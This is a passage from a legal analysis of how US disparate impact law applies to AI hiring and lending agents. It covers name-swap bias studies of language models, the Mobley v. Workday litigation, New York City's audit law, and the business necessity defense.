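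AI agents make it harder to decide whom to count because some of them also recruit. If an agent searches for candidates and contacts them, as Workable's product does, the people it never contacted aren't in the records. Two groups could then have identical selection rates even though the agent skipped most of one group. Repeat applications inflate the count instead, since a person who applies 100 times through the same vendor's system, as Derek Mobley says he did, shouldn't necessarily count as 100 applicants.

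The measured disparity also depends on how the groups are defined. An AI agent that treats people in their forties well and people over 55 badly may show no gap between those over 40 and those under 40. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed employees over 50 to bring a claim as a subgroup, but several other appeals courts have refused such comparisons. Pooling can also hide gaps by race and sex. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored résumés from 0 to 100. The average gap between Black and white applicants was 0.07 points, but that figure combined Black women, who scored 0.38 points above white men, with Black men, who scored 0.30 points below them.

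### When nobody recorded race or age

The hiring example assumes that the employer knows each applicant's group. Many employers invite applicants to state their race and sex, but applicants may decline, and few employers ask for age. If an AI agent reports only names and outcomes, the expert cannot sort applicants by group.

Federal data will also be scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports that larger employers and some other organizations file on the race and sex of their workers. The agency voted 2 to 1 on December 8 to end the collection, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The reports covered workers, not applicants, so they could not have proved the case in the hiring example. But the EEOC used them for sixty years to look for signs of discrimination, and an unusual racial or sex makeup in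 a workforce is often the first sign that a hiring system deserves a closer look.

Lenders face a stricter version of the problem, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about race except for home loans. Experts therefore estimate an applicant's race from name and address. The usual method starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the census who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with her surname are Black and half are white. If Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in her neighborhood, the odds that she is Black rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

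Such estimates are useful for large groups, but errors in them usually shrink the measured gap. If an estimate randomly assigns 200 members of each group to the other, group B's selection rate becomes 15.2% and group A's becomes 19.6%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.78. With 400 errors each way, the ratio is 0.85 and the employer passes the four-fifths test. But errors aren't always random. The method tends to label Black people in mostly white neighborhoods as white. If the AI agent gives those applicants unusually high ratings, leaving them out of the Black group makes the gap look larger than it is.

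### When a second run gives a different answer

An AI agent can judge the same application differently on a second run, and the more steps it takes, the more chances it has to vary.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested a screening process in which one AI agent represented the employer and another argued for the candidate from the résumé. They ran it three times on the same 191 borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, 64 applications passed at least once, and 28 of those also failed at least once. With Claude Opus 4.7, 41 passed at least once, and 21 of those also failed at least once. Changing the procedure altered the results even more. A simpler one-step screen, adjusted to pass about as many applications, passed largely different ones. The résumés were artificial and deliberately borderline, and they carried no information about race or sex, so the experiment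 did not measure disparities. It does mean that a lawyer who reruns the AI agent on the 4,000 applications will not get the same 740 offers.

The original results remain the best evidence of what happened to those applicants. Reruns help show whether the gap is a stable feature of the system, but the expert then has to separate the gap from random variation between runs. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy mistake that the researchers found in their own earlier draft. They had compared the spread among six demographic groups, highest score minus lowest, with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, but the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. Nearly all of the apparent bias therefore came from comparing six scores with two. An auditor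 should compare the spread among six groups with the spread among six repeated runs.

### Applicants who differ in one trait

The expert can also run a name-swap test, submitting invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the two best-known uses of this method on human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with typically Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a smaller but persistent gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

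An and colleagues applied the idea to language models at a much larger scale. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job, with random work histories, education and skills, and names that signaled race and sex. GPT-3.5's scores differed by less than half a point out of 100, but small differences matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of comparable white men. Black women's chances would be 1.7 points higher than those of comparable white men, and white women's 1.4 points higher. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' summary of the published 2025 version, reports that all five models tested scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower.

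Kim and Eisler claim that a model's overall pattern is stable, citing this experiment, which they describe as 500 iterations of evaluation. The 2024 version doesn't support that claim. Its 500 repetitions drew random subsets from scores the model had already produced, so they show that a few odd résumés didn't drive the averages, not that the model would produce the same scores again. The claim may still be right, but testing it would require running the model repeatedly.

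Gao, Jiang and Yan got a different result in the largest recent test of newer models. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, matched to real job postings, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favored women. The researchers attribute the change to the training developers do after a model has learned from text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found moderate gaps in the same direction and suggested the same cause.

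An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favored men by 1.9 points. The experiments used different name lists, résumés and instructions, and the model gave a score in one and a yes or no in the other. The disagreement over Black men may be partly due to grouping, since the later experiment combined men and women when comparing races. Still, because the same model family leaned opposite ways in two careful tests, an employer can't simply assume that either result applies to its own system.

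Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, varying the form of the question. They found little or no bias from names, but when a model compared two résumés side by side, their order significantly changed which one it chose. An AI agent that ranks applicants in pairs could therefore create a disparity if it compares résumés in the order they arrive and one group tends to apply later.

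Older results that appear to show larger disparities still circulate. HR Dive reported a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which AI tools matching 550 real résumés to jobs favored white-associated names 85% of the time and never favored Black men's names over white men's. Those figures show how often the tools favored a group, not by how much. The tools were also retrieval models, which rank documents by similarity, not the models used in current AI agents.

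### Tests of AI agents that take several steps

Most name-swap tests record a model's answer to a single question. Morla and colleagues wanted to test AI agents that act, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Their conditions ranged from a direct decision to a simulated panel discussion, although each was still a single request to the model. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 combinations of model, task and condition. There, a Claude Sonnet model advanced 50% of candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. White men's names also scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, in all four combinations where the researchers found statistically significant differences. The bias didn't grow steadily as the conditions became more complex, but the study used only 24 hiring profiles and 12 in each of the other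 fields, so it could have missed a modest effect.

In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-stage hiring process. Three AI agents playing a technical lead, a colleague and a recruiter screened each candidate, and those who passed went to three more agents playing executives. The candidates came from real anonymized CVs to which the researchers added details such as a name, a university or a career gap. Across 311,494 records from three models, the final hire rates differed little between groups. But in the intermediate records from the GPT model, the agents noted gap-related concerns for 94% of candidates with a career gap and 32% of those without one. Candidates from top-tier universities got higher scores but were hired only slightly more often.

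The researchers conclude that audits of outcomes can miss unequal treatment along the way, but the small outcome gaps may have a simpler explanation. In the baseline for their repair experiment, the committees hired about 93% of candidates, and hire rates can't differ much between groups when nearly everyone is hired. The employer in the hiring example makes offers to only 18.5%, so a suspicion about career gaps or a few extra points for a famous university could decide who gets one. Career gaps also matter for sex discrimination, for the same reason that leave does in the lawsuit against Meta.

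### What a name-swap test leaves out

Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed a name-swap test, because it treated applicants who differed only in name the same way. The disparity came from a difference in schooling between the groups, which a name-swap test removes by holding everything but the name constant.

A name-swap test measures only how an AI agent reacts to names, which is a large omission for a disparate impact claim. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Black men had about 96% of white men's chance of advancing at the 80-point cutoff. If the AI agent in the hiring example reacted to names that strongly and to nothing else, the impact ratio would be around 0.96. A ratio as low as 0.70 would have to come mostly from other things, such as schools, job titles, employment gaps, neighborhoods, and how people write in the chat interview. An employer whose AI agent passes a name-swap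 test can therefore still lose a disparate impact case.

Morla and colleagues found that the names in their test conveyed social class as well as race, so a reaction to a name could be a reaction to either. Even without a name, the languages and hobbies on a résumé can suggest ethnicity or sex. Researchers rarely test age or disability, partly because no list of names captures them. The published experiments therefore provide very little evidence about the age claim in *Mobley*.

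Name-swap tests are better suited to disparate treatment claims, and an employer can run them before it rejects anyone. Real outcomes are better suited to disparate impact claims because they reflect every feature the AI agent reacted to and the real mix of applicants, but a gap in them doesn't show what caused it.

### Compared with human recruiters

An AI agent's decisions can produce a large disparity that is still smaller than the one human managers produced before it. That reduction isn't a complete defense, because the comparison under Title VII is between groups, not between the software and the managers. It does matter when judging whether automation makes discrimination worse.

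Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied a national retailer that switched its 1,363 stores from informal hiring to a computerized test over about a year. Minority applicants did markedly worse on the test, but the stores went on hiring them at about the same rate as before, and employees hired with the test stayed longer than those hired without it. Had the researchers looked only at the test scores, they would have predicted a fall in minority hiring. Presumably the managers' informal judgments had already been screening out many of the same people.

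The largest field experiment with AI interviewers is *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between them. The AI interviews increased job offers by 12% and the number of people still in the job after a month by 17%. Applicants interviewed by the AI system reported sex discrimination about half as often. But human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment tests an AI system that gathers information, not one that rejects people.

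In a field experiment on hiring for a technology job, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that telling applicants AI would assess them narrowed the gap between the shares of women and men who finished the application. The women appeared to expect less bias from software. An employer that looked only at selection rates would miss this benefit, because those rates count only people who finished applying.

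*Better Together* (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to résumé screening or to an AI-led video interview. Candidates selected through the AI interviews succeeded more often with human interviewers who didn't know which track they had come from. But the AI track tended to select younger people with less experience. That may be sensible for a junior job, though an older applicant would want to investigate it.

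### Lending

Loan applications suit these tests well because they consist mostly of numbers. In a 2024 study, Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University took 1,000 real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the gap was widest at lower credit scores. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, a far larger effect than in the hiring experiments. Instructing the models to use no bias removed the approval gap.

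Morla and colleagues found no significant differences in any of their ten lending combinations, and the lowest impact ratio was 0.85. But they used only 12 loan profiles and signaled race through names, while Bowen and colleagues varied race directly. The newer result may reflect better models, a weaker signal of race or too few profiles, so it doesn't establish that the problem is solved.

Before language models, the main worry was pricing by online lenders. Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022) studied loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages. Those companies bear the risk of default and charge for it according to a published grid, so default risk gives lenders no reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same cell. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more. Kim and Eisler put the gap at roughly five to eight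 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on home purchase loans. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $150 to $240 a year.

Online lenders with automated systems had similar gaps on these loans and smaller ones on some government-insured loans. No loan officer who might dislike a borrower was involved, but algorithms can still charge more to people who shop around less. Approval models raise a different concern, as Gao and colleagues note. Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that machine learning predicted mortgage defaults more accurately than older methods but widened the differences between racial groups, an effect that a name-swap test would also have missed.

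### New York City's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated employment decision tool to commission an independent audit of it each year and publish the results. The law covers software that replaces discretionary decisions as well as software that substantially assists them, so it clearly applies to employers whose tools decide without a human. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

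The method would produce a misleading number for the hiring example. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules count the share of each group that scores above the median. An audit of the AI agent's screening scores would give a ratio close to the screen's 0.80, because the screen passes just under half the applicants, and it would not show the 0.70 ratio for offers. Auditors may also combine data from several of a vendor's customers, so an average can hide one employer's poor ratio. The ratios exclude applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the city doesn't let auditors estimate the missing data.

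Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. This discretion also makes the published audits a poor sample, because employers with bad results have a strong incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

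New York City has done little to check compliance with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's own review had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect stronger enforcement because the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

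## Tracing the disparity to a particular practice

The employer in the hiring example can accept every figure from the applicant's expert and still ask what it did to cause the disparity. Title VII requires the applicant to show that a particular practice produced the gap between group B's offer rate of 14% and group A's 20%. She loses if she can show only the gap itself.

*Wards Cove* illustrates the purpose of this rule. The salmon canneries' unskilled jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the skilled jobs mostly to white ones, and the workers asked the courts to infer discrimination from the contrast. The Supreme Court said the contrast meant little without evidence of who was qualified and available for the skilled jobs. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court called for a "robust causality requirement" so that defendants aren't held liable for disparities they did not create. The group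 that won that case lost in the trial court a year later, largely because it had objected to the state agency's discretion over tax credits without isolating a specific policy that caused the disparity.

An employer can still cause a disparity even if it didn't create the difference behind it. Duke Power did not run the segregated schools that left Black workers without diplomas, but its diploma rule kept those workers out of certain jobs. So the employer in the hiring example can't avoid liability just by saying that its AI agent responded to real differences between résumés. The applicant has to identify the step that turned those differences into rejections.

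### The managers at Wal-Mart

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women who had worked for Wal-Mart tried to sue together over pay and promotions. The company left most of those decisions to local managers in some 3,400 stores, and the women argued that this freedom allowed bias to affect the decisions. The Supreme Court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The majority saw letting managers decide for themselves as the opposite of a uniform practice, and found it "quite unbelievable" that so many managers would use their discretion in the same way without common direction. Four justices disagreed.

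*Dukes* was about who can sue together, and the Court did not withdraw its 1988 holding in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* that leaving promotions to supervisors' judgment can itself be an unlawful practice. Kim and Eisler write in their main text that *Dukes* found delegated discretion too vague to count as a practice, but their footnote gives the narrower and more accurate reading, that the women had not identified a common way of exercising that discretion.

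The majority in *Dukes* also accepted that a class action would suit applicants who had all taken the same biased test. An AI agent exercises discretion, as Wal-Mart's managers did, but a company can use the same agent in every store, as it could a test. This gives the decisions the common direction that the managers' decisions lacked.

### The case for algorithms

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law works better on algorithms than on the human decision-makers it was written for. An algorithm is consistent, because it applies the same criteria with the same weights to every applicant, while a manager's opinion of a résumé can change with fatigue or the order of the pile. It is replicable, because an expert can run it again with one input changed. It is also "flat," meaning it is one fixed process, with no moods, office politics or competing motives to untangle. A plaintiff can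 therefore name the algorithm as the particular practice. She doesn't need to know how it works inside, because her claim concerns its inputs and outputs.

Even if the law fits these cases well, few lawsuits have succeeded. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information, since applicants often don't know that software judged them and see only their own results. Among other remedies, Kim and Eisler propose letting testers sue. The Supreme Court allowed this in housing in 1982, when it held that a Black tester could sue after a landlord's staff falsely told her that no apartments were available, even though she never meant to rent one. Testers of hiring software would submit applications from invented people and compare the results.

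The argument is convincing for a frozen screening model, which scores each résumé separately with settings that nobody changes. It needs qualifying for an AI agent, because each of the three properties fails to hold in a different way.

### Consistency, when the AI agent remembers

Kim and Eisler respond to the problem of randomness by arguing that a model's overall pattern stays stable even when single answers vary. This holds in a simple version of the hiring example. Suppose the AI agent decides each case separately and group B's average chance of an offer is 14%. The number of offers in 1,000 decisions then has a standard deviation of at most the square root of 1,000 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 11. A rerun would typically produce between 129 and 151 offers instead of exactly 140, and that variation is too small to hide a gap of this size.

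The answer depends on the decisions being separate, and an AI agent's decisions often aren't. The text a model reads before each answer may include information about earlier applicants, and some AI agents also keep notes. Suppose that after a bad interview with someone returning from a career break, the agent writes itself a reminder to probe career gaps. Later applicants then face a criterion that earlier ones did not. Independent errors tend to cancel out over 1,000 applicants, but a single note shifts every later decision in the same direction.

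A change of model can do the same, and it can produce a disparity that neither version produces alone. Suppose the 4,000 applications arrived over several weeks and the vendor updated the model partway through:

| Period | Group A | Group B | Offer rate for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 540 offers to 2,250 applicants | 90 offers to 375 applicants | 24% |
| After the update | 60 offers to 750 applicants | 50 offers to 625 applicants | 8% |
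| Total | 600 offers to 3,000 applicants | 140 offers to 1,000 applicants | 20% and 14% |

The totals match the hiring example, and the impact ratio is still 0.70. But within each version of the model, both groups received offers at the same rate. The gap arose because the second version was stricter and group B tended to apply later. If the applicant names the model's judgment as the practice, the employer can show that it didn't cause the disparity. She might do better by naming the decision to change the standard partway through a hiring round. Without a record of which version judged whom, neither side would discover that this change caused the gap.

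### Replicability and flatness

An expert who wants to rerun an AI agent needs the same model, instructions, notes and outside information. Vendors retire old models, and if the agent searched the web for each applicant in March, the same searches in November may return different results. For the screen, the expert can get around much of this by feeding the recorded context back into the model and changing one detail. The chat interviews are harder to rerun because the agent chose its questions in response to what people typed. Since the conversations with 1,900 applicants can't be repeated, an expert could simulate them, but the employer's lawyer would challenge the simulation method at length.

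A tester who submits invented résumés to an AI agent learns how it behaves that day, with the notes it has accumulated by then. The agent may have behaved differently when it rejected the applicant.

Kim and Eisler describe flatness as one model with one set of inputs, one set of weights and one output. Many AI agents don't fit that description. Zhao and colleagues' simulated hiring committees used six AI agents for each candidate who reached the second stage, and a commercial product may combine models from several suppliers. Kim and Eisler seem aware of the difficulty, since they mention that a plaintiff can't see which algorithm does what in a chain of intake, résumé parsing and scoring. They would probably reply that the chain still has no hidden motives, and that a court can judge it as a whole. The first point is fair, but Title VII allows the second only if the applicant proves that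 the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis.

Even so, comparing AI agents with people mostly supports Kim and Eisler. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision, and a manager leaves no instructions to read. The agents would be more like managers if a retailer gave each of its 3,400 stores a copy of the same agent and let each copy build up its own notes. The copies would start out identical and then diverge, and after a year a defense lawyer could compare them to the managers in *Dukes*.

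### What the applicant can name

The applicant in the hiring example can challenge several practices in her complaint and drop the weak claims after she sees the employer's documents. The claim against each practice depends on a different record.

| Practice | Record that proves what it was | How to test whether it caused the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The objective the employer or vendor set, with the date of any change | Rerun the screen with a different goal |
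| The instructions | The full prompt, including the vendor's part | Remove one instruction and rerun |
| The model version | The version behind each decision | Compare the groups within each version |
| The tools and data sources | Each search or lookup, and what it returned | Replay decisions with one source withheld |
| The threshold | Every applicant's score and the cutoff | Count who would have passed at other cutoffs |
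| Running without review | Workflow settings, and logs of who opened which file | Have recruiters judge a random sample and compare the gaps |

The threshold is the easiest practice to prove, because the stored scores are enough without running the AI agent again. The decision to run without review is the hardest. *Watson* gives the plaintiff a basis for naming that decision as the practice, since letting an AI agent decide without guidance is much like letting supervisors decide without guidance. But she would have to show that the lack of review caused the disparity. The employer can reply that recruiters would have approved the same 740 offers, and it may be right, because people often follow a ranking.

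*Griggs* suggests that she does not also have to identify which feature of the résumés caused the disparity, though employers will argue that she does. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* challenged the Wonderlic test as a whole, and nobody asked them which questions Black workers got wrong. A model that combines hundreds of details into one score is similar. Isolating the feature would still help her, because it would make the employer's defenses easier to answer.

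Federal law gives a plaintiff limited help with the records. An EEOC regulation requires employers to keep the hiring records they make for a year and, if someone files a charge, to keep the relevant ones until the case ends. It doesn't clearly require them to record an AI agent's working steps. California has a stronger rule, which requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A lawyer who suspects that an AI agent caused the disparity should immediately write to the employer and the vendor and ask them to preserve the prompts, notes and version history, because routine deletion could destroy them within weeks.

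### The screen and the interview

The applicant in the hiring example must prove the effects of the screen and the interview separately, unless she shows that the process can't be divided for analysis. Her prospects therefore depend on the stage at which the AI agent rejected her.

If it rejected her at the screen, she is in a fairly strong position, because chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap there, even though the screen just meets the four-fifths rule. The screen also accounts for most of the final gap. At group A's overall rate of 20%, group B would have received 200 offers instead of 140. Had group B passed the screen at 50% and done no better in the interviews, it would have received 175, so correcting the screen alone closes 35 of the 60. (The 45 missing offers calculated earlier came from comparing group B with the average for everyone.)

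If the AI agent rejected her after the interview, the gap at that stage could be due to chance, so she would rather rely on the ratio for the whole process. She probably can't, because the records show who passed each stage, so the two stages are easy to analyze separately.

Congress named a single memorandum as the legislative history that courts may use to decide when several requirements count as one practice. The memorandum gives the example of *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama required prison guards to meet a minimum height and a minimum weight. Both requirements were meant to measure strength, so a court could treat them as one practice. The applicant could similarly argue that the screen and the interview both measure candidates against the AI agent's standard for a good employee, using the same prompt and model. The argument is reasonable, but I know of no court that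 has ruled on it for an AI agent.

A plaintiff would have a stronger argument for challenging the whole decision process as one practice if the AI agent had no fixed stages. Suppose it reads part of an application, asks a question, looks something up, returns to the application and decides, in a different order for each person. There may then be no elements to separate. The more freely an agent chooses its steps, the better it fits the exception for processes whose elements can't be separated for analysis. Poor record-keeping may have the same effect. An employer that logs nothing can't easily show that a given component was harmless, and it may have to justify the entire process.

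An applicant who sues over age discrimination can't count on the exception, because Congress added it to Title VII in 1991 but not to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, older police officers lost because they showed only that a pay plan was less generous to them and did not identify a specific practice within it.

The opposite problem arises when one stage harms a group and the next makes up for it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required employees to pass a written test before they could become permanent supervisors. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed. The state then promoted from those who passed, and 23% of all the Black candidates got the job, compared with 13.5% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the good final result was no defense, because Title VII protects individuals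 and the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion.

Even if the AI agent's interviews had favored group B enough to bring it up to 200 offers, the 600 people in group B whom the screen rejected could still challenge the screen. An employer that audits only final offers would miss that risk, and an AI agent with many internal steps could expose the employer to several such claims.

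### What counted as one policy in *Mobley*

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is testing these rules with hundreds of employers instead of one. In 2025 he asked to notify other rejected applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim, and he had to show that they were similarly situated. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy," namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

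Workday objected that customers choose whether to use its AI features. The judge responded by limiting the group to people whom the AI assessed and did not recommend, and only if that result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." A "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, and she told the two sides to work out the cutoff.

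Workday also objected that the effect would vary between employers, especially for a feature that allegedly learns from each customer's existing staff. The judge replied that effects vary in nearly every large disparate impact case. In a case about Costco's promotion of women, the company's expert pointed to regions with no sign of discrimination, but the court still accepted nationwide statistics because top management set the promotion practices.

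Kim and Eisler treat this ruling as proof that an algorithm is the kind of practice the women in *Dukes* failed to identify. The ruling is weaker support than they suggest, because the judge was deciding whether to send out notices. She described the standard for that decision as close to plausibility, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls it a low bar. She also expressly left Workday free to show later that its AI "does not operate in a unified way."

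In July 2025 the judge treated HiredScore as part of the policy, over Workday's objection. Workday called it "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform," according to HR Dive. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* (2025) reports that HiredScore's Spotlight feature also considers location, education and years of experience, while Candidate Skills Match concentrates on skills. The judge put off considering differences between the algorithms until Workday asked to break up the group.

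A month later, her *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) put the burden on the plaintiffs to show, at the final stage, that Workday's AI did not recommend them. They must do so using information from the employers that rejected them, most of which aren't defendants. The Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) records that the plaintiffs asked for six more months in January 2026, complaining that Workday's documents were late or incomplete.

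### The filings of autumn 2026

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this. A shared training method would help the plaintiffs by giving different employers' results a single cause.

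Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the class action and one asking the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments. The court has not yet ruled on them.

Workday says that Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters, are three products rather than one policy. Two companies built them and trained them on different data. This is a good argument against a single class, but the judge could divide the plaintiffs by product, so it is a weak argument against the claim itself.

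It adds that each customer switches the features on and configures them. How much that matters depends on what the settings do. Two employers that set different pass marks on the same test are still using the same test. But if customers supply the criteria themselves, Workday's software looks more like the spreadsheet in the judge's 2024 ruling, and each customer has its own practice.

The lack of age data is more serious. Workday says the data exchanged in the case contains none, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyze age. A plaintiff can't show a disparity between older and younger applicants without some way to tell them apart. The judge foresaw this in 2025 and suggested graduation year or work experience as a substitute, but someone would have to collect and analyze that data for it to help.

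Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation, which is an element of the claim. At this stage, the plaintiffs have to persuade the judge that evidence common to the group could prove causation, though they don't yet have to prove it. That will be harder without an expert who says it could.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the AI made no difference. Employers turned away the people who join such a case, so their outcomes will look alike in both groups. Most applications also end in rejection. BIN 1230 gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and more than 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications.

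A better comparison would use everyone who applied to those employers. If older applicants succeeded at 0.85 times the rate of younger ones at employers without the features, and at 0.70 times the rate at employers with them, the difference would suggest that the AI features increased the disparity, provided the two sets of employers were otherwise similar. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be better still. Both methods need the missing age data.

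Workday's remaining argument is that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Some of that evidence should exist, because Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data but make an exception for court orders.

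Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing age claims, its members can still pursue their claims individually, but each would have to trace a few rejections to software whose records belong to someone else. The applicant in the hiring example has a simpler task because there is one employer and one AI agent, and the records of all 4,000 decisions are in one place if they were kept.

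## Testing the business necessity defense

Suppose the applicant in the hiring example has proved that the AI agent's screen, which passed 50% of group A and 40% of group B, caused a disparity. The employer must now show that the screen is job related and consistent with business necessity, which is hard to do without knowing what criteria the AI agent used.

### How good the reason must be

Under *Griggs*, a requirement must have a manifest relationship to the job. The Supreme Court explained how to prove one in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill made applicants for skilled jobs pass tests, including the Wonderlic test that Duke Power had used. Four months before trial, the mill hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study comparing workers' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of them.

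The Court held that an employer must show, by "professionally acceptable methods," that a test predicts or significantly correlates with important parts of the work. The mill's study failed for several reasons. Scores matched the supervisors' opinions in some groups of jobs but not in others, and nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors used to compare people. The study also focused on workers near the top of the job ladder, most of them experienced and white, while the mill gave the tests to newcomers who were younger and often not white.

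Congress did not define "business necessity" in 1991, but one stated purpose of the Act was to codify the concept as the Court had developed it in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. *Albemarle* is one of those decisions, so courts still apply it, but they disagree about how much it requires employers to show. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Lanning* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police, that a cutoff must reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Several other appeals courts accept a significant correlation with important parts of the work. Under the stricter rule, the employer in the hiring example would have to justify the cutoff that excluded 2,100 of the 4,000 applicants, as well as the scores.

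The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, also explain in detail how to validate a test, and courts have long used them as guidance. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes their planned rescission as removing a roadmap and a safe harbor for employers, while the defense stays in the statute. Judges will probably keep using the Guidelines' principles, since much of the content comes from *Albemarle* and from professional testing standards, but this isn't settled.

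The age act's defense is easier for employers to meet. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the city had given junior police officers proportionately larger raises to match what neighboring departments paid. The Supreme Court held that this was a reasonable factor other than age and did not ask whether the city had an option that would harm older workers less. The employer must still prove the defense, as the Court held in *Meacham* (2008). An EEOC regulation lists relevant considerations, such as whether the employer limited its supervisors' discretion and checked the effect on older workers. An employer that set no limits on an AI agent's discretion and never tested it would do badly on both.

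Under the Fair Housing Act, a landlord or lender may keep a policy if it can prove that the policy is "necessary to achieve a valid interest," in the words of *Inclusive Communities*. HUD's regulation, which may not remain in force, also requires the justification to rest on evidence rather than speculation.

The Office of Legal Counsel, whose June 9 opinion does not bind courts, would accept any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It would also presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements, such as the one Duke Power lost its case over, are job related.

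The office relies on *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court said defendants should have "leeway" to explain their policies, and on cases in which courts read "necessary" to mean merely useful. But the Court also required defendants to prove necessity in the passage about leeway. Even in *Wards Cove*, which Congress thought too generous to employers, the Court ruled out a "mere insubstantial justification." A presumption in the employer's favor also fits poorly with a statute that requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related.

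The office has a better point about paperwork. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of validation study alone, more than a small business could reasonably manage. This is a good argument for simpler guidelines, but it doesn't show that employers need no evidence.

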